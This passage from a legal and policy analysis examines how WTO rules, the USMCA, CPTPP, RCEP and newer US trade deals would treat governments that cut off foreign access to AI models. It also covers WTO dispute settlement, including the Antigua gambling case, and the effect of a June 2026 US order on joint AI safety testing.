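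The *Origin Marking* panel declined to list possible emergencies and said that it would look at the effect on international relations, whatever the cause. If one country's model gave it a sudden military advantage and its neighbours mobilised their armies, a panel could find an emergency before anyone attacked, based on the governments' actions rather than the model's power.

The reply is weaker for a risk that governments still manage through ordinary diplomacy. An emergency clause that covered every serious future danger would also cover many energy, medical and communications technologies. The steel case shows why panels worry about this, since the United States described a long-running surplus of metal as an emergency.

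A government that wants to act before relations break down may not need the security exception. A safety rule that applies to all companies may not breach any trade rules, and the general exceptions do not require a breakdown in relations. But a limit based on nationality is harder to defend under the general exceptions, because they test whether a measure is necessary and whether it discriminates.

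WTO members could also agree on what the security exception covers. *Security exceptions under the GATS*, a legal commentary on Article XIV bis, suggests that they define "national security" and "essential security interests" and adopt procedural guidelines for governments that invoke the exception. For AI, members could specify what evidence of a dangerous capability would justify a temporary limit. Negotiating with the United States would be difficult if it continued to insist that no one else may judge whether the exception's conditions are met.

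## Do digital trade agreements protect access more than WTO rules do?

Several newer agreements promise users abroad more protection than the GATS does. They forbid governments from restricting the transfer of business information across borders, so a Canadian company that loses access to an American model might have a claim even though the supplier is American. But most of these agreements also have a wider security exception, which a government can use without showing that there is a war or other emergency. The protection is therefore most useful against limits that a government cannot plausibly connect to security.

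### Opening every sector that a government does not reserve

A GATS schedule opens only the sectors it names. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, uses the opposite method, known as a negative list. Its services chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Cross-Border Trade in Services* (2023), applies national treatment, MFN and market access to every service within its scope unless a government has reserved the right to depart from them. There are two main kinds of reservation:

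- Annex I lists existing measures that conflict with these duties. A government may keep them, and may amend them if the new version is no more restrictive than the one it replaces.
- Annex II lists sectors and activities in which a government may also adopt new restrictions.

For hosted AI, this removes much of the argument about classification. Canada would not have to prove that a chatbot is data processing, because the chapter covers even services that the negotiators did not foresee. A panel would need to classify the chatbot only to decide whether it falls within a reservation. Global Affairs Canada's *Technical summary of negotiated outcomes* describes reservations as a way to keep flexibility in particularly sensitive sectors. A government that wants this flexibility for AI therefore has to foresee the need for it, whereas under the GATS it can leave the sector out.

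The negative list mostly helps foreign suppliers, so it matters most for inward limits. The chapter also bars governments from requiring a foreign company to open a local office before selling across the border. A developer in Toronto could therefore sell access to its model in Texas without a subsidiary there, unless a reservation applied.

A customer abroad gains much less from the chapter. It covers trade "by a service supplier of another Party", so a Canadian customer of an American AI company has the same problem as the bank in Osaka had under the GATS. Even a Canadian-owned laboratory in California may have a weaker claim to serve customers abroad than it would under the GATS. The chapter extends market access to foreign-owned companies that supply a service in the host country's territory, and the United States could argue that answering prompts from Toronto is not supplying a service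 in the United States.

Two other provisions of the USMCA chapter make nationality-based limits easier to defend than they are under the GATS. The first allows a panel comparing foreign and domestic suppliers to consider whether the government distinguished between them for "legitimate public welfare objectives". Under the GATS, a government can raise its purpose only under the exceptions. The second lets a government deny the chapter's benefits to a company that people from a non-member country own or control, if the government's own rules prohibit dealing with that company. The United States could use this to deny benefits to a Chinese-owned company with real operations in Vancouver. The GATS has no comparable provision when the owners come from another WTO member.

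### The ban on restricting data transfers

Article 19.11 of the USMCA, which is in a different chapter, is the most useful clause for a user who has been cut off. It bars a government from prohibiting or restricting the electronic transfer of information across borders when the transfer is for the business of a "covered person" (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023).

People usually discuss such clauses in connection with laws that keep personal data inside a country, but the clauses apply equally to other information that leaves. If the United States blocks an AI model's answer from being sent from a data centre in Oregon to an office in Calgary, it restricts a transfer of information. Canada doesn't have to show that the company sending the answer is Canadian.

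Suppose an engineering consultancy in Calgary uses an American company's hosted model to check its bridge designs, and the US government orders American AI companies to stop serving foreigners. Canada's claim against the order would depend on who is a covered person, whether a model's answer counts as information, and whether an exception applies.

#### Which users the clause protects

The USMCA definition includes service suppliers, investors and their investments in another member country. The consultancy sells engineering services, so it should qualify. A factory in Ontario that sells only goods and has no investments outside Canada probably does not. The definition also leaves out certain financial companies, which a separate chapter covers.

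The Digital Trade Agreement that the United States and Japan signed in 2019 gives broader protection than the GATS. It covers any person or enterprise of the other country, as well as local companies that that country's investors own or control ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade*, 2019). The bank in Osaka would therefore qualify, although it had almost no claim under the GATS.

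| User who loses an American model | USMCA, if the user is Canadian | US–Japan agreement, if the user is Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering consultancy | Yes | Yes |
| Factory that sells only goods at home | Probably not | Yes |
| Self-employed translator | Yes | Yes |
| Student writing an essay | Probably not | Probably not |

A student in Montreal who uses an American AI service is not running a business, but the AI company is. The USMCA's definition of a "covered person" refers to a service supplier "of a Party" rather than "of another Party". Read literally, that might include the AI company itself. Canada could then argue that the company's answer to the student is a transfer of information for the business of a covered person.

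This reading is probably wrong. The definition refers back to the services chapter, which defines a service supplier "of another Party", and trade agreements do not normally protect companies from their own governments. The agreement with Japan avoids the ambiguity by referring to "the other Party". Even under that agreement, a student in Osaka might benefit indirectly if the AI company in California were Japanese-owned, because the company would then be a covered person.

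#### Whether a model's answer is information

The USMCA does not define "information", but its definition of personal information treats data as a kind of information. In ordinary language, a page of text or a block of code is information too. The prompt that the consultancy sends to Oregon would also qualify.

The United States would argue that its order restricts access to a service, and that the halt in information transfers is only a side effect. If every online service counted as a transfer of information, the data clause might undo the reservations that governments negotiated in the services chapter. The digital chapter confirms that measures affecting electronic services are subject to the services chapter, including its exceptions and reservations.

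Canada could answer that this provision preserves the reservations without making the services chapter the only one that applies. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, supports this answer. Under its e-commerce chapter (Thư Viện Pháp Luật, *Hiệp định TPP*, 2015), the data duty does not apply to measures that a government has reserved under the services chapter. That exception would hardly be necessary if the data duty never applied to restrictions on services.

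Canada could also cite the Commerce Department's own theory that using a hosted model is an export. It would be awkward for the department to argue that a foreigner's use of a model sends technology out of the country without sending any information.

Canada seems to have the better argument, although no panel appears to have interpreted the clause. Canada's case would be easier to make if the consultancy wanted to download model weights, because sending a file across the border transfers information, whether or not the file counts as a good.

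The clause does little for foreigners inside the United States. If a Canadian-owned consultancy in New York sends prompts to a data centre in Oregon, no data crosses a border. The GATS, by contrast, protects the New York firm better than the customer abroad. Like the GATS, the clause binds only governments.

#### Whether public policy justifies the restriction

A government may restrict transfers if this is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. The restriction must be no greater than necessary, and the government may not apply it as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade.

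Preventing cyberattacks is surely a legitimate objective. A panel might accept a brief suspension while engineers repaired a flaw in a model's safeguards. A lasting ban on the Calgary consultancy would be harder to justify if the AI company could block dangerous requests or check its customers. The June exemptions let some operators of critical infrastructure keep the model. Exempting American power companies but not an equally secure Canadian one would look arbitrary.

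A footnote makes the defence harder for some outward limits. A restriction fails the test if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and so puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that let an AI service send answers to Seattle but not to Vancouver would therefore fail if it put Canadian consultancies at such a disadvantage.

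A rule based on nationality might not fall under the footnote. The June order covered a Canadian in Texas on a work visa but, at least on paper, not an American citizen in Vancouver. The United States could therefore argue that the order did not distinguish solely by whether information crossed the border. Canada would then have to rely on the broader ban on arbitrary discrimination.

The NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) lists three of these data clauses together. The CPTPP requires governments to "allow" transfers and has a similar public policy test, but not the footnote. The agreement with Japan has the footnote but protects any covered person from competitive harm, not only service suppliers.

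The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which includes China, Japan, Korea and the ASEAN countries, is much weaker. A government may restrict data transfers when it considers this necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote confirms that the government itself decides what is necessary. Other members could still object to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

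These clauses can tightly constrain ordinary regulation. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* concludes that Canada's commitments under the CPTPP and the USMCA could ultimately make its future data protection policies ineffective. The same strictness helps a customer in Calgary who wants to challenge an American rule.

### Why the digital products clause mostly helps suppliers

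The USMCA and the US–Japan agreement also forbid discrimination against "digital products". The term covers computer programs, text, images and other digitally encoded products that are made for commercial sale or distribution and can be transmitted electronically. A footnote leaves open whether they are goods or services, so a panel wouldn't have to settle that question for downloaded model weights.

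Article 19.4 of the USMCA requires each member government to treat digital products from other members no less favourably than other like digital products, including those from non-members. If the United States allowed downloads of a Korean model but banned a similar Canadian one, Canada could complain even if no similar American model existed.

The clause protects a product based on where it comes from or who made it. An American model is still an American product when a Canadian wants to use it, so the Calgary consultancy ordinarily gains nothing from the clause. A Canadian developer that the United States shut out would have a much better claim.

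There is also some doubt about whether hosted models count as digital products. The developer could transmit the program electronically, but it keeps the program on its own computers and sells access. Canada might argue that a hosted model is still a computer program, or that each answer is a digital product. The first argument seems better, because an answer written for one customer is not obviously a product made for commercial sale.

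The words "contracted for" and "commissioned" may give users a narrow argument. Suppose the consultancy commissions an American laboratory to train a version of its model on Canadian building codes. If the consultancy made the contract in Calgary, Canada could argue that this version is a digital product commissioned in Canada. An American ban on delivering it might then discriminate against it by treating it less favourably than similar versions commissioned by American companies. This argument would not help someone who subscribes to the standard model.

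The clause could also protect some products its drafters probably did not have in mind, because it covers digital products first made available commercially in another member country, whatever the developer's nationality. If a Chinese company launched a model in Mexico before selling it elsewhere, the clause could cover that model, and Mexico could object if the United States banned it while allowing similar ones.

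One provision, Article 19.10, refers directly to users. In it, the three governments recognise that consumers in their territories benefit from being able to use the internet services of their choice. But they do not promise that benefit, and the article does not require a government to protect consumers in another country.

### A wider exit for security

The USMCA's security clause, Article 32.2, lets a government apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). Unlike Article XIV bis of the GATS, it does not limit these measures to military supply, nuclear materials and emergencies. Article 29.2 of the CPTPP (DFAT, *Exceptions and General Provisions*) and Article 4 of the US–Japan agreement use the same wording.

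Because of this omission, the United States would not have to show under the USMCA the kind of emergency that it failed to establish in its WTO cases. It could restrict an AI model simply because it considered the model too dangerous for foreigners to use, even while its relations with Canada were friendly.

The panel in Russia's transit case relied on the list to justify its review, and without a list a panel has less to review. Canada could reasonably argue that the United States must still invoke the clause in good faith, but the United States would probably answer that the words "it considers" settle the matter.

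RCEP goes further for data transfers. It lets a government take any measure it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and states that "Such measures shall not be disputed by other Parties." If China's draft export controls took effect and China refused a licence to install a restricted model in an Osaka data centre, Japan could argue that the refusal restricted the transfer of information. China could end that argument by invoking security under this clause.

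EU trade agreements generally limit security exceptions to a list of circumstances like the one in the GATS. The EU's 2016 agreement with Canada, for example, ties security measures to military supply, nuclear materials, or war and other emergencies. A government that restricted AI because of its capabilities alone would have roughly as much difficulty justifying the restriction under these agreements as at the WTO.

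| Agreement | Promise to a business user abroad | Security exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GATS | Almost none | Limited to listed circumstances |
| USMCA | May not restrict information transfers without a necessary public policy reason | Whatever the government considers necessary |
| US–Japan agreement | The same, for a wider group of users | Whatever the government considers necessary |
| CPTPP | Must allow information transfers, with a similar public policy exception | Whatever the government considers necessary |
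| RCEP | May not prevent information transfers, but decides for itself what public policy requires | Whatever the government considers necessary for data transfers, with no right to dispute it |

The outcome for the Calgary consultancy may therefore be much the same under either treaty. Canada would probably lose under the GATS because the consultancy is only a customer. Under the USMCA, Canada could probably show a restriction on information transfers but would then face the security clause. The June order is especially difficult to challenge because it invoked national security from the start.

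The data clause is more valuable when a government restricts access for reasons other than security. Suppose American data centres were short of computing power and the US government ordered AI companies to serve domestic businesses first. Canada would have a claim under the USMCA that it lacked under the GATS, and the United States would find it harder to argue in good faith that security required serving every American restaurant chain before any Canadian hospital. Invoking security anyway would also mean telling an ally that serving its hospitals was a threat.

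### Agreements at the WTO and in Europe

A broader agreement at the WTO, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, would not give users much more. The Japan Economic Foundation reports that interim arrangements for it emerged from the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026. The foundation describes the agreement's rules as the most basic kind, such as those on the legal validity of electronic contracts and signatures.

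These rules make it easier to buy an AI subscription online, but they don't oblige a government to let its companies sell one. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 had no general duty to allow data transfers. The United States declined to support it, saying that its security exception, among other things, needed more work.

The EU signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore in May 2025 and has negotiated one with Korea. The EU usually prohibits particular restrictions on data transfers, such as requiring companies to store data on local servers, whereas the USMCA bans restrictions in general. An order to stop serving foreigners does not require local storage, so a complaining government would have to show that the order fell under another prohibited practice. The security exception may be narrower under an EU agreement, but a breach may be harder to show in the first place.

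### Asking partners to match American export controls

Some recent American agreements could add to the limits on AI access. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a survey by a technology industry association, counts ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" that the United States had concluded by August 2026. All ten forbid the partner to discriminate against American digital products, and most also cover digital services. Because the partner makes the main promises, they would help an American AI company enter Indonesia but not help an Indonesian company keep access to an American model.

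The October 2025 *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) also requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its domestic regulatory process. Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" those controls.

If this duty had applied during the June order, Malaysian businesses would have lost Anthropic's models along with everyone else abroad. Malaysia might also have had to stop a local cloud company from reselling access to the models. The word "backfill" is more troublesome because the agreement does not define it. It could cover a Malaysian company that sold a comparable model to customers the order had cut off, even if that model contained no American technology.

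Another article covers limits on incoming services. If the United States restricts imports of a service from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. An American ban on Chinese hosted models could therefore lead to a similar ban in Malaysia. But Malaysia would still owe China MFN treatment under the GATS. Its promise to Washington would not excuse a breach, so it would need an exception of its own.

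Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) reads these duties much more narrowly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes the export control article as cooperation that remains subject to Malaysian law. It also says that Malaysia has to match an import restriction only when the two countries share the security or economic concern, and only after discussions. The agreement refers to a "shared" concern, which partly supports the ministry's reading on import restrictions. Its reading of the export control article is harder to accept, because a duty to align with all American controls is stronger than a duty to cooperate.

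The agreement also lets the United States, as a reward, take Malaysia's cooperation on security into account when it administers its export controls, if it decides that Malaysia is cooperating. Because the MFN rule in the GATS doesn't protect customers as such, the United States is largely free to give easier access to its AI to countries that copy its limits.

Malaysia may never have to carry out any of this. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified the agreement. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the deal was based on, and the following month Malaysia's trade minister called the deal "null and void". According to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026), neither side had given formal written notice to end it, so its legal status was unclear. CCIA still included it among the ten in August.

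The United States has continued to negotiate such deals. In November 2026 it signed a joint statement with Thailand. Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026) reports that officials still had to review the legal details before signing the full agreement. The preamble to Taiwan's agreement, published by World Trade Scanner, refers to greater "alignment on economic and security matters", but a preamble alone does not require Taiwan to match any particular control.

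The USMCA, which its three governments are reviewing, is under similar pressure. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no legal change to the digital chapter as of 18 October 2026. The US Trade Representative is taking comments on the review until 12 January 2027.

Talks on economic security have moved faster. According to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Economic Security*, the subject was on the agenda in the first three US-Mexico rounds of 2026, and in July Mexico brought its dual-use export controls closer to American ones. The previous December, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had proposed model text for adding economic security commitments to the USMCA. Mexico could therefore keep its right to receive American data while taking on a duty to help enforce American limits.

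### A pledge written for users

American software companies have proposed a promise that deals more directly with customers losing access. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance's *US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026) urged the State Department to agree with Japan on "continuity of service". Each government would say that it intends not to materially interrupt lawful access by the other country's people and businesses to its own suppliers' commercial digital products and services.

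The wording protects both the bank in Osaka and a student there as customers. Nobody would have to prove that an AI's answer counts as information or that a foreigner owns the AI company. The two governments could still act against a specific security threat, but they would make their best efforts to keep the action narrow and temporary and to give advance notice as far as practicable.

The alliance has a commercial interest in this, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and foreign customers may hesitate to depend on a service that the US government can cut off. It proposed a non-binding political commitment and did not rely on the data clause that the United States and Japan signed in 2019. Still, the pledge would commit a government to confining its response to the threat it has identified, which the 2019 security exception does not require. The June order would have been difficult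 to reconcile with that commitment.

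## What can a country do if its access is cut?

A government can bring a WTO case, but it takes years, and the United States can block an unfavorable ruling by appealing. A successful complaint leads at best to a change in the rule or permission to retaliate, and the businesses that lost access receive no compensation. Other routes may be quicker, but they depend on bargaining power or promises the government obtained beforehand.

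### An eighteen-day order and a procedure that takes years

Suppose Japan had complained on 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, because the order cut off Japanese companies' branches in the United States. Japan would first have had to request consultations. It would then normally have had to wait 60 days, or 20 if the matter was urgent, before it could ask for a panel. Even in an urgent case, the wait would normally have lasted until 2 July, but Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

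The later stages take much longer. *US – Gambling* began in March 2003, according to International Law Group's *World Trade Organization*, and the WTO arbitrators who decided its last stage list the main dates from April 2005 onwards:

| Stage | Limit or target in WTO rules | *US – Gambling* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 if urgent | March to July 2003 |
| Panel | Six to nine months | July 2003 to November 2004 |
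| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | January to April 2005 |
| Time to comply | Usually up to 15 months | April 2005 to April 2006 |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 90 days | July 2006 to May 2007 |
| Arbitration over retaliation | 60 days | July to December 2007 |

The security cases were slow too. Qatar waited 20 months for a panel report on its complaint against Saudi Arabia, and China waited more than four and a half years for one on American steel tariffs.

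A panel can examine a measure that has already ended, but it usually makes no recommendation because there is nothing left to change. A ruling on the June order might still have helped Japan argue against the next one. The panel procedure is better suited to lasting rules, such as the American chip rule of November 2026.

### How a losing government blocks a ruling

WTO members adopt a panel report almost automatically unless one side appeals. If one side does, they can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body has finished with the appeal. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal, and every WTO member has to agree to each appointment. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, and since December 2019 there have been too few members to hear a new appeal. All seven seats are now vacant (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body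 that it keeps non-functional*).

An appeal today therefore never ends, so the report does not become binding and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void".

On 23 June 2026, while the order to Anthropic was in force, the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's seats, the 98th time it had refused, according to Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026). Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports a later refusal. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States said that members had not addressed its "fundamental concerns" with dispute settlement. It has mainly complained over the years that the Appellate Body created obligations governments never accepted.

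The United States has also blocked a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. It did so after a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that American tax credits favouring domestic content broke WTO rules (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). It would probably do the same if it lost a case about AI, since it denies that panels may review its security measures.

Governments still bring cases. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel on additional US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A favourable panel report can help in negotiations even if it never becomes binding. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to take countermeasures when the other side appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body and refuses another form of appeal. A large economy can credibly threaten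 countermeasures, but Kenya would find that much harder.

### An appeal system without the United States

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration in place of the usual appeal process for disputes among themselves. According to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, 16 members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in March 2020, relying on an article in the WTO's dispute rules that permits arbitration. A participant that loses a panel case against another can appeal to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, whose decision is binding.

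Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states, as well as China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The United States is not a member, and India, Korea and Kenya are also absent from the participants' list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

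This makes Chinese limits easier to challenge than American ones. If China refused a licence to install a restricted model in Osaka, Japan could bring a complaint that China could not block by appealing. Japan would still have to show a breach, which may depend on whether model weights are goods. Japan might have a stronger legal claim against the United States but no way to enforce it. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

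### What Antigua won

Antigua brought its case while the Appellate Body still worked, and won. Its experience is the best available guide to what a small country can gain from winning a services case.

After the United States failed to comply, Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year. It assumed that compliance would have opened the whole American remote betting market. In USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007), the United States put Antigua's loss at no more than $0.5 million a year and said the claim was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product.

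The arbitrators first had to decide what the United States would have done if it had complied. Two of the three thought it unreasonable to assume that it would have opened the whole market. Its public morals defence had failed only over horse racing, so they assumed it would have opened only that part. The third disagreed because the ruling had condemned the laws themselves, not just their treatment of horse racing.

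The WTO arbitrators then made two estimates, one from a consultancy's revenue figures and one from employment in Antigua's betting industry:

| Annual loss | From revenue | From employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in American business after 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for competition from the region | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11 per cent | $18 million | $14 million |
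| After allowing for growth in American demand | $23 million | $18 million |

The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded up to $21 million. The decision about horse racing mattered most, since it removed almost nine-tenths of the loss that remained after the adjustment for competition. The arbitrators, who described themselves as "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties", also had poor data, partly because Antigua's betting companies did not have to report their revenues.

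A government is supposed to retaliate first in the sector where the breach occurred, but Antigua bought almost half its imported goods and services from the United States, so restricting them would have raised prices at home. Even ending all trade would have reduced American exports by less than 0.02 per cent. The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year of its protection for American copyrights, patents, trademarks, industrial designs and trade secrets.

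WTO members gave permission in January 2013, but Antigua appears never to have used it. According to Card Player, the plan had not gone into effect when Antigua's newly elected government offered the United States another settlement in 2014. Gaming Intelligence's *Antigua and Barbuda back before WTO in iGaming dispute* reports that Antigua's ambassador later put the cost of the ban at $315 million since 2003. That equals fifteen years at the arbitrators' rate of $21 million a year.

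The United States replied in 2018 that Antigua's demands were "extreme" and that WTO rules did not provide for monetary payments, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). It also said it had made repeated offers, which Antigua considered worth less than one per cent of the damage. In August 2026 the United States was still refusing to pay (Wilkinson, 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*).

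The United States has paid when the other side had more leverage. In 2014 it paid Brazil $300 million to settle a dispute over cotton subsidies. Brazil also had permission to retaliate, but on a much larger scale, and its economy was big enough to make American exporters worry about retaliation.

A small state that depends on foreign AI would be in a weaker position than Antigua. Antigua was an exporter, and the arbitrators measured its lost exports. If Kenya lost access to American models, most of the harm would fall on hospitals, banks and other users, and most of it would not count as lost exports.

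The award could be smaller still if the ban had a legitimate aim. Suppose the United States justified most of an AI ban under the general exceptions, but its defence failed because it had exempted a few favoured companies. Arbitrators who followed the majority in Antigua's case might count only the trade affected by that exemption.

Retaliation would not bring back the service either. Kenya could hurt itself by restricting other American software. Suspending intellectual property rights might let Kenyans copy American films, but it would not give them a hosted model, because the weights stay on the supplier's computers.

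### Why cut-off companies get nothing

When a government loses a WTO case, the panel recommends that it bring its measure into line with the rules. The winning government can retaliate to press for this, but must stop once the other complies. Arbitrators generally count losses only from the end of the period for compliance, so a government that withdraws its measure in time owes nothing for the years before. A consultancy in New York that lost a contract during the June order would receive no payment even if its home government won.

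The two governments can agree on compensation, but it is voluntary and usually consists of better market access for another product or service. A government that receives money has no WTO duty to pass it on to the companies that lost business.

Companies generally cannot enforce WTO law in national courts. The 1994 US statute that implemented the WTO agreements allows only the federal government to sue under them. Private parties cannot challenge official action by arguing that it conflicts with the agreements. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order therefore relied on American law.

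EU courts are almost as closed to claims based on WTO rules. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that it would not normally review EU laws against those rules. It reasoned that doing so would deprive the EU of negotiating room that its trading partners kept. The Court makes narrow exceptions, such as for an EU measure meant to implement a particular WTO obligation.

The court applied the same approach to compensation in *FIAMM* (2008). The EU had lost the bananas dispute, and the United States retaliated with duties on unrelated European products, including an Italian company's batteries. The company asked the EU for damages and got none. Retaliation over AI could likewise fall on businesses unrelated to AI.

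### Other routes

No government appears to have used a formal trade remedy over access to an AI model. The closest examples are China's complaint about chip controls and its 2020 protest in the Council for Trade in Services over app bans.

**Regional panels.** Canada could bring a claim under the USMCA. A panel should finish about six months after its members take their seats, and neither side can appeal. But the United States can ignore the result. Mexico and Canada won a case against it about car parts in December 2022, and it had not complied two years later. The US–Japan digital trade agreement has no panels, so its wider protection for the bank in Osaka depends on diplomacy. RCEP excludes its e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement. The CPTPP has panels, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

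**Questions at the WTO.** A government can ask for an explanation in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services without preparing a legal case. The council meets only a few times a year, so an eighteen-day order could begin and end between meetings. Governments can also raise the issue at the WTO's regular reviews of each member's trade policy, as Antigua's neighbours did when they pressed the United States to obey the gambling ruling, according to Antigua News Room's *OECS calls for US to comply with WTO panel ruling*. That pressure has not produced a settlement.

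A country can bring a **non-violation complaint** against a measure that is lawful. Japan, for example, might try one over an American export ban. The United States has argued that such complaints are the proper way to respond to another member's security measures. But a government that loses does not have to withdraw the measure. It only has to make an adjustment that both sides accept, such as better access for another service, and it could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

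The EU's **Anti-Coercion Instrument**, a regulation in force since December 2023, lets the EU restrict another country's trade, investment or access to public contracts if that country uses economic pressure to change an EU or national policy. The June order would have been a poor case for it, because the United States was not demanding anything from Europe. A threat to cut off AI models unless the EU repealed a digital law would fit much better. Even then, the procedure is slow, because the European Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case before the member states vote, and the EU then has to seek a negotiated solution.

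**Contracts and negotiated guarantees.** Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June "without any contractual remedy", according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A better contract could provide for refunds, help with moving to another supplier and as much notice as the law allows, but it could not oblige an American company to defy a US government order. If the contract also called for a spare copy of the model weights to be kept abroad, placing it there might require an export licence.

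Only the government that controls the supplier can promise not to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that small and middle powers negotiate access guarantees, much as American software companies have proposed for Japan. A country is more likely to get one if it can offer something in return, such as sites for data centres. But a government could break a purely political guarantee as quickly as Commerce issued its letter.

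Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend running models locally, sharing computing capacity with neighbours and keeping open-weight models as a backup. A model that a hospital has already downloaded keeps working if a foreign government later cuts off access. But the backup may be less capable. They cite a British and American government test from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that used Kimi K3 to look for weaknesses in its own networks would have had a useful but clearly weaker substitute, and might also have had to justify its reliance on a Chinese model to the American government.

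## How do these rules affect international coordination on AI safety?

If governments test AI models together and one of them withdraws access, trade rules give the others almost no protection. A government is largely free under trade rules to offer access to its hosted models as a reward to countries that adopt safety rules, but a group of countries that wants to keep out AI from outside the group is more constrained. The June 2026 order unsettled American allies, although their statements about it are better documented than what they changed in response.

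### Joint testing before and after the June order

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests powerful models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release (parliamentary record, Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The British government had used the test results to advise companies and regulators. The order therefore came too late to stop pre-release testing of those two models.

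The order could still have stopped any further work, because the licence requirement covered every foreign person and neither government announced an exemption for allied institutes. But the minister said only that the models were unavailable worldwide and that the UK was in touch with Washington, not that AISI had lost a particular project. The EU's loss is clearer. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

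The exemptions of 26 June did not help foreign institutes, because the organisations on Commerce's list were all American, according to Chatham House.

| Who | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, including any safety researchers | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed only for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
| Foreign staff of the listed organisations | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed only for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
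| Foreign safety institutes and researchers abroad | Licence needed for both models | No change | No licence needed, but Anthropic still limited access to Mythos 5 |

Cooperation between the American and British institutes resumed quickly, and on 23 July they published their joint test of Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers switched off some safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure the models' maximum capabilities. This requires more access than ordinary customers have.

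A less formal American request in September did more to interrupt British testing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", and said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

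Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

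On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

There is a reasonable case for the American request. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American networks, the government has good reason to want those flaws repaired before more people use the model. A short delay would do the UK little harm. But AISI needs time to test a model and developers need time to act on the results, so a review that lasts until launch day leaves no time for a second assessment before release.

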